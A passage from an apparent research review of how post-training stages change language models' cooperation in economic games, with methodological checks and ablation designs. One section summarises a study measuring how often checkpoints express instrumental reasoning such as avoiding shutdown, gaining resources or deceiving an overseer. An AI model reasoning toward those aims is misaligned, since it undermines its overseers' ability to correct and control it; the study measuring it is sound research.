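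A simpler possible explanation for the base models' advantage is that they continue the pattern of a person's earlier moves. A one-shot game has no earlier moves, so a model has only the payoffs to go on and will predict poorly if it reads them poorly. When the prompt shows several moves, a model can predict well by continuing the pattern, as pretraining trained it to do. Comparing both models with a simple rule that repeats the person's last move would show how much of the base models' advantage comes from copying patterns. Changing the payoffs while keeping the history fixed would show whether the base models also use them.

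Under either explanation, the wins don't show which model cooperates more, because how well a model predicts people's choices doesn't determine how often it cooperates when it plays. Suppose people cooperate in two situations and defect in two others. One model gives cooperation probabilities of 90, 90, 70 and 70 percent, and another gives 30, 30, 10 and 10. Both correlate perfectly with the human choices, although the first model would cooperate 80 percent of the time on average and the second 20 percent. The 213 wins are therefore evidence that post-training changes how these models respond to a history of play, but not that it makes an agent more or less cooperative.

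### A broader test of human-likeness

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about psychology experiments in general. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's session from the instructions to the last answer. Economic games are a small part of the dataset, which also includes memory tests, word judgments, gambles and many other tasks.

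They tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families and scored each by its negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual response. A model that gives the response a probability of 100 percent scores 0, one that gives it 50 percent scores 0.69, and higher scores are worse. Post-trained models scored worse than their base models in almost every direct comparison, but the differences were small. The average effect size (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added vision. By the usual convention, even 0.2 is a small effect.

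The gap has widened in recent models. It was 0.02 for instruction-tuned Qwen2 models, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. But post-training can make a model more or less human-like, depending on what it rewards. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset, predicted people better than its base model did on tasks outside its training data, with an effect size of 0.28.

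Binz and colleagues report their main results without chat templates because all the models, including those that come with a template, did better without one. An experimenter who used the template only for chat models would have found a larger gap between them and the base models.

The two studies agree about multi-round play but not about gambles. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made prediction worse in every domain, including risky choice, whereas *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* found that chat models predicted lottery choices better than base models. The session records may explain the difference, since a model that sees a person's earlier gambles has a history to continue. The two results are also not fully independent, because both studies use the repeated games from Akata and colleagues and the same large collection of one-shot games.

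### Sharper answers with the same preferences

A chat model can also differ from its base model by giving the same answers more consistently, which is called sharpening. Suppose a base model cooperates with a probability of 60 percent, so its odds of cooperating are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If post-training triples the log-odds, which cubes the odds, the odds become 1.5³ = 3.375 and the probability rises to 3.375/4.375, or 77 percent. The preferred action is still the same, and the training need not have involved cooperation. Lowering the sampling temperature to a third of its original value has the same effect.

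Sharpening can also look like a stronger response to the partner. Suppose the base model cooperates 60 percent of the time with a generous partner and 40 percent with a hostile one. Sharpening that triples the log-odds changes these rates to 77 and 23 percent. The difference between partners grows from 20 to 54 points, which gives an interaction contrast of 34 points even though the model has gained no new social skill.

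One way to separate the two is to collect the probabilities for many prompts and fit a straight line:

log-odds(chat) = *a* + *k* × log-odds(base)

Pure sharpening gives *a* = 0 and *k* greater than 1, so no prompt moves from one side of 50 percent to the other. A general shift toward cooperation gives a positive *a*. In theory, reward training can produce such a shift. If training maximizes a reward *r* minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, then ideally each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. With two actions, this adds (*r*(C) − *r*(D))/β to the log-odds of cooperating, so a reward that consistently favors the cooperative answer raises *a*.

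The fit has to use each prompt separately, because averages can mislead. If a base model cooperates with a probability of 45 percent on four-fifths of the prompts and 90 percent on the rest, its average is 54 percent. Tripling the log-odds on every prompt lowers the average to 48 percent, which looks like a change of preference although the model still favors the same option on each prompt.

Sharpening is unlikely to fully explain the results of the two prediction studies. It would raise the negative log-likelihood whenever a person makes the less expected choice, so Binz and colleagues also measured accuracy, which depends only on which answer the model ranks first. Post-trained models were less accurate too. In the bargaining games of *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Llama-3-8B's correlation with human choices was 0.45 for the base version and −0.22 for the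 chat version. The chat model leaned slightly toward accepting offers that people refused, which sharpening the base model's preferences would be unlikely to cause.

Sharpening is still large enough to matter. Yang and colleagues measured it with the branching factor, the exponential of the average uncertainty (entropy) per token. A model with a branching factor of 6 is about as unpredictable at each step as a fair six-sided die. Across several tasks, post-trained models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of an answer, the drop could be tenfold, from about 12 to 1.2. In many game prompts, the model writes its action first, where the narrowing tends to be strongest.

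They also looked for the stage responsible, by having checkpoints write stories:

| Models | Effect of SFT on the branching factor | Effect of preference training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | Falls 42.3% | DPO: falls 20.5% |
| OLMo-2 13B | Falls 14.9% | DPO: falls 25.6% |
| RLHFlow checkpoints | Falls from 4.05 to 2.35 | DPO or PPO: falls from 2.35 to 2.17 |

SFT narrowed the outputs most in two of the three cases, and DPO did in the third. A version of DPO that kept collecting fresh preferences during training avoided part of the later narrowing. An experimenter therefore can't correct for a single stage, and each comparison of checkpoints needs its own estimate of *k*.

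These figures don't translate directly into choice probabilities. A model that is equally likely to produce either of two synonyms has a branching factor of 2, even though both words mean the same thing. A story also has far more possible continuations than a choice between two actions.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues let the base version of Llama-3-70B write most of an answer but took a word from a small chat model whenever the base model was uncertain. A few such words, mostly near the beginning, were enough to narrow the base model's later output. The prompt's last words are therefore part of the treatment. If an experimenter gives the base model an assistant-like opening, that opening may produce some of the effect of post-training and make the measured difference between the base and chat models too small.

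### Reasoning before the choice

Chat models often explain themselves before they answer, and base models may not. If both can write freely, the difference between their answers combines the effect of post-training with the effect of reasoning, which can be very large.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play a one-shot public-goods game in which four players each started with 100 points and contributions to the pool were doubled. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When they made it write a set number of reasoning steps before answering, cooperation dropped sharply at five or six steps and was 33 percent at 15. Asking the model to reflect on its answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 57.7 percent. The weights were the same throughout. In one trial, the last reasoning step was to ensure self-interest, although the prompt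 had not told the model to pursue it.

The researchers also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, all from 2024 and early 2025. The numbers show how many times out of 100 each model cooperated:

| Models (ordinary / reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
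| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Only the last row compares a single model with reasoning on and off. Its differences are the smallest apart from DeepSeek's 3 points in the prisoner's dilemma, where V3 hardly cooperated to begin with. The models in the other rows also differ in training, so the falls of 76 points or more for OpenAI and Google combine the effect of writing out reasoning with that of whatever else changed between the two models. GPT-4o's own drop shows that reasoning alone can have a large effect, though it didn't in Claude.

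The models' cooperation could also reflect a preference for Option A, because the cooperative choice always had that label and always came first. In two other games, Option A was to punish a player who had been uncooperative. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of 400 trials across the four games, which could be kindness combined with strict enforcement of norms, or simply a habit of picking A. It also gave away 47 percent of its points on average in the Dictator game, which had no lettered options, and this suggests that habit doesn't fully explain its behavior. GPT-4o punished in only 13 of 100 trials in one of the games, so it did not always pick A. Reversing the options would have been an easy way to tell the two explanations apart.

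In repeated games, the effect of reasoning spreads to partners. Li and Shirado had groups of four players, drawn from GPT-4o and o1, play ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5 percent to below 50 percent as the GPT-4o players contributed less over time. The o1 players earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

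A comparison of base and chat models should vary reasoning as a separate factor with two levels. In the direct condition, the prompt ends where the action belongs, so neither model can reason first. In the reasoning condition, the prompt leaves space for reasoning before the action. If the models differ only in the reasoning condition, the experimenter can insert the same written reasoning into both prompts and measure each model's action probabilities after it. If the gap disappears, it came from what the models wrote, and if it remains, it came from how they acted on what they wrote.

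### Checks that both models must pass

Before comparing cooperation rates, the experimenter should set thresholds for a few tests and run them on both models in the same format as the main experiment. The numbers below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

| Check | Procedure | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | Add up the probability on the action tokens, or count usable sampled answers | At least 80% in every condition |
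| Comprehension | Ask what each player earns in each of the four outcomes | At least 90% correct |
| Swapped labels | Exchange the labels, so that A means cooperating in half the prompts and B in the other half | Cooperation changes by less than 10 points |
| Neutral labels | Replace words such as "cooperate" with arbitrary letters or symbols | Comprehension stays at 90% |
| Swapped order | List the cooperative action second | Cooperation changes by less than 10 points |
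| Obvious best action | Change the payoffs so that one action is better for both players whatever the other does | At least 90% choose it |
| Changed payoffs | Raise the reward for defecting in several steps | Cooperation does not rise, and falls by the last step |

The test has to measure how much the cooperation rate changes when the order of the options is reversed, as well as the average over both orders. A model that always picks the first option cooperates 100 percent of the time in one order and never in the other, so its average of 50 percent looks like indecision. With sampled answers, 400 independent runs per order give the difference between orders a standard error of at most 3.5 points, so a true difference of 10 points should be visible.

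The obvious-action test needs two versions, one in which the action called cooperation is best for everyone and one in which the other action is. A model that cooperates without considering the payoffs passes the first and fails the second. The payoff test is harder to interpret because a consistently generous player might cooperate no matter how much it gives up. If a model fails only the payoff test, the experimenter can keep it in the comparison and report that its cooperation doesn't depend on how much it gives up. If it also fails the obvious-action test, it is probably not using the payoffs at all.

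A model that still understands the game under neutral labels has passed the check, even if it stops cooperating. The change in behavior shows that its earlier cooperation depended on the wording of the original label.

When a base model fails, the experimenter should exclude its cooperation rate from the comparison rather than count it as a 50 percent baseline. Dropping the base and chat pair is honest, but it limits the claim to models that can take the test. In the largest study, this left fewer than half of the possible comparisons. A few solved examples in the prompt may help the base model answer. They should come from unrelated tasks and use each label and position equally often, because the model may copy any pattern in them. If that fails too, the experimenter can train a copy of the base model only on the answer format and use that copy as the starting point for the comparison.

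## Comparing released checkpoints across training stages

A base model and a chat model that both pass these checks still differ by everything the developer did between them. Some developers also publish checkpoints from the stages along the way, so an experimenter can look for the stage at which behavior changes without training anything. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose lineages with at least three public checkpoints: the base model, an SFT checkpoint, and a reward-tuned checkpoint, which is one that the developer trained further on preferences or rewards.
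2. Confirm from the developers' documentation that each checkpoint started from the weights of the one before.
3. Run the same games on every checkpoint, with the same prompts and sampling settings.
4. Subtract one stage from another within each lineage, and only then average across lineages.

The second step needs care because a checkpoint's name may not show which model it was trained from. InternLM2 has two public pretrained models with 7 billion parameters, and the SFT checkpoint comes from the one called "base". The other had extra pretraining, so comparing the SFT checkpoint with it would mix the effects of that pretraining and SFT. Base and post-trained checkpoints may also come from different organizations. Hugging Face's Zephyr starts from a Mistral model, for example, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade from Alibaba's Qwen3.

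If every lineage has all three stages, taking the differences between stages within each lineage and then averaging them gives the same result as comparing the stage averages. It also shows how much the effect varies between lineages, which in practice is a lot.

### Seven lineages with short and long histories

In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues applied this design to 21 checkpoints from seven lineages, using seven games with 84 payoff settings in total. For each setting, every checkpoint made 20 one-shot decisions and played ten 200-round games against copies of itself, for a total of 17,640 repeated games. Players could see the two most recent rounds in five of the ten games and the forty most recent in the other five. In the prompts, the researchers gave a 99 percent chance of another round and asked players to aim for long-run points, but did not mention that play would stop after round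 200. Players wrote a short rationale before each choice.

The main question was whether post-training strengthens the memory curse, which Liu and colleagues had described as a fall in cooperation when agents see longer histories. The table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the visible history grows from two rounds to forty. It averages the six two-action games and lists the Traveler's Dilemma separately because players in that game choose from many possible claims.

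| Lineage | Reward training | Base | SFT | Reward-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | DPO | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | DPO | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| Zephyr-7B (from Mistral-7B) | DPO | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Tülu-3-8B (from Llama-3.1-8B) | DPO | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | GRPO | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2-7B | RLHF | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B (from Qwen3-8B) | RLHF | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
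| **Mean** | | **−1.17** | **−8.11** | **−10.93** |

On average, the decline was 6.93 percentage points larger in the SFT checkpoints than in the base models, and a further 2.82 points larger in the reward-tuned checkpoints. In six of the seven lineages, the decline was larger at both post-trained stages than in the base model. The exception was InternLM2, where the base model lost 7.6 points and post-training reduced that loss.

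SFT accounts for most of the average effect, but not in every lineage. In Nemotron-Cascade, RLHF added more to the decline than SFT did, while in OLMo-3, DPO undid about a third of what SFT had added. The effect also varies by game. In the Assurance game, a longer history hurt the SFT checkpoints less than it hurt the base models.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a feedback loop. When a model cooperates less after its partner defects, the partner then sees a worse record, and if neither readily returns to cooperation, the losses build up over 200 rounds. Self-play alone can't test this explanation.

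### Lower cooperation, with an important exception

The post-trained checkpoints also cooperated less overall. The next table shows averages over the seven lineages with forty visible rounds. The last column shows how much cooperation drops between the payoff value most favorable to it and the least favorable, according to a straight line fitted across each game's four main payoff values.

| Game | Base | SFT | Reward-tuned | Fitted drop: base / SFT / reward-tuned |
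|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58.2% | 37.7% | 37.0% | 2.9 / 9.8 / 10.5 pp |
| Common-pool resource | 64.9% | 30.6% | 23.5% | 2.6 / 4.6 / 4.2 pp |
| Donation | 53.8% | 13.9% | 9.7% | −0.2 / 1.8 / 2.3 pp |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 75.6% | 46.9% | 39.7% | 9.8 / 10.2 / 12.8 pp |
| Assurance | 86.8% | 76.4% | 78.0% | 0.0 / 7.7 / 12.0 pp |

The pattern is the same in the Trust game but reverses in the Traveler's Dilemma. On a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed claim) to 100 (the highest), the average claim was 39.5 for base models, 67.1 after SFT and 61.6 after reward training. Two players who both claim a high amount earn more than two who both claim a low one, so the post-trained checkpoints look more cooperative in this game.

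A lower rate isn't always worse for the group either. In the public-goods and donation games, every contribution adds to the group's total, and the post-trained checkpoints earned fewer points on average. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, every volunteer after the first bears the cost without adding any benefit. Suppose three players volunteer independently with probability *p*, and volunteering costs 0.875 of the benefit. Each player's average payoff, as a fraction of the benefit, is then 1 − (1 − *p*)³ − 0.875*p*. This is 0.36 at the base models' average rate of 70.2 percent for this cost and 0.44 at the SFT checkpoints' 42.3 percent, so the group that volunteers less earns more.

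### Base models that ignore the payoffs

The averages for base models are hard to interpret, because they combine very different kinds of behavior. These are the contribution rates in the public-goods game as the return on a contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which triples the private cost of contributing:

| Lineage | Base | SFT | Reward-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.8 → 99.9% | 40.7 → 37.3% | 34.1 → 36.3% |
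| DeepSeekMath | 98.6 → 98.8% | 35.6 → 35.4% | 3.8 → 3.1% |
| Tülu-3 | 98.5 → 98.4% | 50.6 → 26.2% | 45.4 → 18.0% |
| Zephyr | 47.9 → 47.9% | 56.8 → 51.6% | 90.6 → 84.1% |
| InternLM2 | 36.9 → 37.9% | 46.4 → 34.4% | 54.4 → 40.7% |
| OLMo-3 | 20.3 → 4.8% | 8.5 → 4.9% | 16.1 → 9.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16.8 → 12.8% | 63.9 → 46.1% | 50.7 → 28.7% |

Five of the seven base models hardly react to the payoffs, and three of those contribute about 99 percent of the time. Each of those three might be unconditionally generous, or it might be repeating one label without using the rules. Either way, it can't show a decline as the history gets longer, because nothing in the prompt changes its choices.

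If the base model never responded to the record of play, "amplifies" in the paper's subtitle is inaccurate, because post-training introduced that response rather than amplifying an existing decline. This would fit the account in which post-training mainly changes how a model interprets the prompt.

Liu and colleagues do not mention swapping the labels or the order of the options to tell generosity from a preference for a particular label or position. SmolLM2's base model took the cooperative action about 99 percent of the time in all five games in the table of averages, yet its average claim in the Traveler's Dilemma was only about 4 out of 100, where a generous player would claim a high amount. A model that always picks the first option would produce both results if the prompts listed the cooperative action first and the claims in ascending order. Liu and colleagues also do not state whether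 the post-trained checkpoints received their chat templates.

Liu and colleagues reply that base models follow the same procedure, writing a rationale and then choosing, and that some react to history, since the base models of InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade declined by 7.6 and 6.0 pp. This shows that not every base model ignores the prompt. However, InternLM2 is a weak example because its base model barely reacted to payoffs in any of the five games and may just have continued the pattern of earlier moves. It is also the only lineage where post-training made the decline smaller.

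In Qwen3, the base model of Nemotron-Cascade, the volunteering rate fell from 98 to 82 percent as the cost of volunteering rose, and cooperation fell with a longer history. Both responses grew stronger after post-training. OLMo-3's base model responded even more to the cost, with volunteering falling from 83 to 30 percent. After SFT, the rate fell only from 41 to 27 percent as the cost rose. Post-training therefore weakened the response in the base model that most clearly responded to the payoffs, although it strengthened the response on average.

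The lineage results make it possible to check how much the three base models near 99 percent matter. Without their lineages, the extra decline with a longer history shrinks from 6.9 to 4.6 pp at SFT and from 9.8 to 6.3 pp at the reward-tuned stage. The effect is about a third smaller but keeps its direction. The differences in level are much less stable:

| Game | Reward-tuned minus base, seven lineages | Without the three lineages |
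|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −21 pp | +20 pp |
| Common-pool resource | −41 pp | −20 pp |
| Donation | −44 pp | −10 pp |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | −36 pp | −9 pp |
| Assurance | −9 pp | −3 pp |

In the public-goods game, the estimated effect changes sign when the lineages with the highest base rates are dropped. Dropping them introduces its own bias, because it is bound to make post-training look more favorable to cooperation. The second column is therefore no better an estimate than the first, but it does show that the claim of lower cooperation depends heavily on three base models that may not have been playing the game. Screening out base models that fail the obvious-action test would avoid the problem.

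### One-shot decisions and repeated play

The SFT and reward-tuned checkpoints have both learned to follow instructions, so comparing them avoids the problem with base models. The table shows how much more often the reward-tuned checkpoints cooperated than the SFT checkpoints, in percentage points, first in one-shot decisions and then in repeated play with forty visible rounds. For the Traveler's Dilemma, it shows the difference in claims.

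| Game | One-shot | Repeated | Lineages in which the difference fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 | 5 of 7 |
| Common-pool resource | +3.5 | −7.1 | 5 of 7 |
| Donation | −1.7 | −4.2 | 4 of 7 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 | 7 of 7 |
| Assurance | +1.9 | +1.6 | 3 of 7 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | +2.5 | −5.5 | 5 of 7 |
| Trust | −3.9 | +0.2 | 2 of 7 |

Reward training raised cooperation on one-shot questions in the public-goods game, the common-pool resource game and the Volunteer's Dilemma. In repeated play, however, average cooperation was lower than after SFT in all three games, which a safety evaluation using only one-shot questions would miss. This decline was consistent across lineages only in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In the other two games, the lineages differed so much that the average describes few of them. In repeated public-goods games, for example, GRPO lowered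 DeepSeekMath's average contribution rate from 36 to 4 percent and DPO raised Zephyr's from 54 to 89 percent, while the mean change across all seven lineages was less than one point.

The two kinds of test differ in more than feedback from partners, because one-shot prompts also leave out the record of past rounds and any mention of future ones. The shift could therefore come from that record, the instructions about the future, or the way choices build on each other over 200 rounds.

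### Giving every checkpoint the same record

To separate these influences, Liu and colleagues also tested single decisions with fixed histories. In the first test, the scripted histories covered 2, 10 or 40 rounds, and some prompts had no history. In one version of each prompt, they told players that this was the final round. In another, they gave a 99 percent chance that the game would continue, told players that others would see their actions later, and asked them to maximize long-run points.

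A player who thinks ahead should cooperate more when told the game will continue, but the checkpoints clearly did so only in the common-pool resource game. There they restrained themselves 15 pp more often on average, and the effect grew from 6 pp for base models to 14 pp after SFT and 25 pp after reward training. In the public-goods game the average effect was −0.5 pp. In the Traveler's Dilemma, where lower claims are less cooperative, claims fell by 13 points under the continuing instructions, and this effect also grew with each stage. Post-training seems to have made the checkpoints more sensitive to statements about the future in both the resource game and the Traveler's Dilemma, but in the Traveler's Dilemma the extra sensitivity lowered cooperation.

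The second test used saved records from public-goods games, spread across early and late rounds. Each SFT and reward-tuned checkpoint decided with the record either shown or hidden. Showing it reduced contributions in every condition:

| Instructions | Checkpoint | Record hidden | Record shown | Effect of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game continues | SFT | 58.2% | 41.9% | −16.3 pp |
| Game continues | Reward-tuned | 63.4% | 41.4% | −22.0 pp |
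| Final round | SFT | 51.5% | 35.8% | −15.7 pp |
| Final round | Reward-tuned | 46.6% | 34.6% | −12.0 pp |

Records affect players' choices even in the final round, when nobody can respond to a defection and contributing always lowers the player's own score. Concern for future earnings can't explain this effect. Resentment of past free-riding could explain it, or the model could be continuing the pattern in the record. Hiding the record also shortens the prompt, so replacing it with unrelated text of the same length would be a better control.

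The record has a larger effect on the reward-tuned checkpoints than on the SFT ones when the game continues, but a smaller effect in the final round. That reversal is 9.4 pp, with an uncertainty interval from −24.3 to +2.5 pp, so it may be noise. A more basic limit is that the shown-or-hidden test included no base models, so it can't confirm the central claim, which compares base models with post-trained ones. Running the same records through the base checkpoints would take little compute and would show whether the contrast remains when partners and histories are the same.

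### Following one model through seven stages

Three checkpoints give a coarse picture of a long training process. Nemotron-Cascade allows a closer look because NVIDIA published its intermediate checkpoints. The developers ran reinforcement learning in one domain after another instead of mixing the domains (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Nemotron-Cascade*). After SFT, they applied RLHF, then trained the model on following explicit instructions, then on mathematics, code and software engineering.

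Liu and colleagues tested all seven checkpoints on nearly the same payoff settings as before. The table averages the six two-action games:

| Checkpoint | One-shot | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible | Change with longer history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Qwen3-8B) | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% | −6.4 pp |
| SFT | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% | −10.6 pp |
| RLHF | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% | −19.9 pp |
| Instruction following | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% | −11.7 pp |
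| Mathematics | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% | −11.6 pp |
| Code | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% | −7.5 pp |
| Software engineering | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% | −10.4 pp |

With forty rounds visible, the first and last rows differ by only 0.2 pp. Comparing only the base and final models would have suggested that post-training had almost no effect on cooperation, even though cooperation fell by 16 pp during post-training and then rose by more than that. The effect of RLHF also depended on the test. It raised one-shot cooperation by almost 12 pp but lowered long-history cooperation by 7 pp.

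Cooperation recovered with instruction-following training, which rewards a model for obeying explicit constraints on its answer. It rose by 17 percentage points with the long history, 15 in one-shot decisions and 9 with the short history. This may be because the model took the request to maximize long-run points more literally. But the one-shot prompts didn't mention future rounds, so this can't be the whole explanation.

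The checkpoint may instead have become less sensitive to the stakes. In the five games where all players have the same role, the fitted drop across payoff values shrank from 12.6 percentage points after RLHF to 0.8 after instruction-following training (with forty rounds visible). It returned to 12.6 points by the code stage while cooperation stayed high, so lower sensitivity to the stakes can't explain the later rates. Repeating the RLHF and instruction-following tests without the long-run objective, and with the action labels swapped, would narrow down the causes.

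The stronger reaction to history mostly lasted longer than the change in level. The six-game average declined more for all six post-trained checkpoints than for the base model. The code checkpoint's extra decline was only 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points across five runs, and it disappeared when the Trust game was excluded.

The choice of checkpoint also affected the main result. For the seven-lineage comparison, Liu and colleagues used the RLHF checkpoint, which has the largest history-related decline of the seven. If they had used the last checkpoint, this lineage's extra decline relative to its base model would have been about 4 pp instead of 13 or 14, and the seven-lineage average would have been roughly 8.4 pp instead of 9.8. A plan written before the tests should therefore name the checkpoint or include every available stage.

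### Changes within a single stage

Behavior can also rise and fall within one stage. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same intermediate aims useful, such as avoiding shutdown, gaining resources or deceiving an overseer. The researchers gave 76 written scenarios about such behavior to 16 checkpoints: one after SFT, one after DPO, 13 from reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the final model. GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed instrumental reasoning.

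The share of such answers was 25.0 percent after SFT and 38.2 percent after DPO. It reached 46.1 percent at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 22.4 percent at step 800 and 11.8 percent in the final model. A researcher who compared the SFT checkpoint only with the DPO checkpoint would conclude that post-training makes the problem worse, while one who compared it only with the final model would conclude that post-training reduces the problem.

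The peak at step 200 deserves little weight. The rate was 34.2 percent at step 175 and 38.2 percent at step 275, and with 76 scenarios, the rise from step 175 to step 200 is a change of nine answers. A second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 percent of the answers at step 200, compared with 88 percent for the final model. The broader pattern is more convincing. Rates stayed between about 34 and 46 percent from DPO to step 450, then declined at each of the next five checkpoints. Between the SFT checkpoint and the final model, instrumental reasoning disappeared in 13 scenarios and appeared in 3.

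Part of the decline could be an artifact of the method. Alparslan and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If later checkpoints reason at greater length, the cap might cut off more of their answers before they reach a plan of action, leaving less for the judge to flag. Counting the cut-off answers at each checkpoint would show whether this happened. The researchers also found a decline from 35.5 to 22.4 percent in the 32-billion-parameter version, but they tested only its SFT and final checkpoints, so they could not tell whether the decline followed the same pattern.

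These scenarios involve no payoffs or partners, so the result does not carry over to cooperation. Its practical lesson is that two or three checkpoints can show that behavior differed at those points, but not that it changed steadily in between.

### What a training stage contains

Even with closely spaced checkpoints, the effect of a stage combines the effects of its algorithm, data and length. DeepSeekMath's GRPO and Zephyr's DPO moved public-goods contributions in opposite directions, but the base models, SFT data and reward data also differed, so this doesn't show that the algorithms have opposite effects.

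Developers choose the order of the stages. Wang and colleagues put RLHF before the other reinforcement learning, partly because it made answers less wordy and improved later reasoning. In another NVIDIA model, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLHF came after training on verifiable rewards and software engineering. RLHF might have a different effect there, because the model had already learned to solve problems for reward.

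Training stages with the same label can also differ in content. For Nemotron-Cascade's SFT, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote all the responses to the coding prompts. Imitating them may pass on habits that R1 acquired in its own reinforcement learning, so the SFT checkpoint may show effects of reward training even though it hasn't yet had any itself. Post-trained checkpoints may also have more than one mode. Nemotron-Cascade reasons at length or answers at once depending on a flag in the user's message, and its developers applied the instruction-following stage only in the mode without reasoning. An experimenter who doesn't fix the mode may mistake an effect of the mode for an effect of the training stage.

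*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* compares 17 models from six families, grouped as base, instruct and reasoning versions. Some of the instruct versions had only SFT, some had SFT and DPO, and others also went through reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore treat each result as the cumulative effect of all training after pretraining and do not attribute it to a particular stage.

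In the test stories, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. In the false-belief version, the first character is away during the move and should expect the object in its old place. In the true-belief version, the first character sees the move. The wording of the question had a large effect. Models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones when the text described where the character "thinks" the object is instead of where the character goes to get it. Instruct models had about 1.4 times the base models' odds of a correct answer, and reasoning models had about 2.1 times. Instruct training weakened the effect of wording, while reasoning training strengthened it.

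The researchers tested 50 pretraining checkpoints from each size of OLMo 2 and saw this pattern develop before any post-training. At the end of pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter model got 94 percent of the "thinks" questions right when the belief was false and 19 percent when it was true. With the other wording, it got 54 and 90 percent. Checking pretraining checkpoints can keep an experimenter from attributing a pattern to SFT when SFT only adjusted it.

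### When the base model is not a clean starting point

A released base model may already have learned about the assistant persona before post-training, because recent web text contains chatbot conversations and developers can add questions with model-written answers to the later part of pretraining. If so, the difference between the base and SFT checkpoints would measure what SFT added to this earlier exposure, and would understate the total effect of training on assistant-style text. Two lineages would also be hard to compare if one base model had been trained on much more of this text than the other.

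Coopshift's base models come from different developers and years, so their training data probably contain different amounts of chatbot dialogue. Their behavior in the games can't show how large the differences are, because a base model that writes a sensible rationale may have learned to do so from chatbot transcripts or from ordinary exam solutions. When the training data are public, experimenters can search them. The false-belief researchers searched the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 data for copies of their test stories and found none. A similar search could count dialogues with an assistant and identify which training phase introduced them.

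Experimenters can test the effect of mid-training directly by running the same games on intermediate checkpoints from just before and just after it. OLMo 2, for example, had a separate mid-training phase between pretraining and SFT, meant to add specialized knowledge, and this phase made no meaningful difference on the false-belief stories. The same comparison for cooperation would show whether the change that experimenters attribute to SFT had already begun in the base model. If the data are closed and no earlier checkpoint is public, it is safer to describe the result as the effect of a developer's post-training on that particular base model than as the effect of turning a pure text predictor into an assistant.

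## Running fine-tuning ablations from a shared base model

Researchers usually can't isolate the effect of one training ingredient by comparing released checkpoints, because they can't rerun the developer's training without it. In a fine-tuning ablation, they train the shared base model themselves, with and without the ingredient. If the resulting models behave differently by more than chance would explain, the ingredient (or whatever replaced it) is the cause.

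A small research group can fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model dozens of times, but it can't repeat a large developer's whole pipeline. An ablation therefore shows what a training component does in one particular recipe, and that effect may not explain why a particular commercial model cooperates.

### The arms and what each pair shows

An ablation of assistant training needs these arms (groups of runs that get the same training):

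- Untouched base: the base model with no further training.
- Format only: a few thousand factual multiple-choice questions, each answered with just a label.
- Placebo: the format examples plus neutral text, such as human-written math solutions, with as many tokens as the full training.
- Full assistant training: the format examples plus the whole set of assistant examples.
- Full training minus one ingredient: three separate arms, one without helpfulness dialogues, one without refusals and one without examples about cooperation and fairness. Neutral text takes the place of whatever the researcher removes.

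Each pair of arms gives a different contrast. The cooperation rates here are invented:

| Contrast | Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Format only − base | 52 − 95 = −43 pp | Learning to answer in the required form |
| Placebo − format only | 50 − 52 = −2 pp | More training on neutral text |
| Full − placebo | 66 − 50 = +16 pp | The assistant examples as a whole |
| Full − full without helpfulness | 66 − 58 = +8 pp | Helpfulness dialogues, given the rest of the mix |
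| Full − full without refusals | 66 − 67 = −1 pp | Refusals, given the rest of the mix |
| Full − full without fairness | 66 − 60 = +6 pp | Fairness examples, given the rest of the mix |

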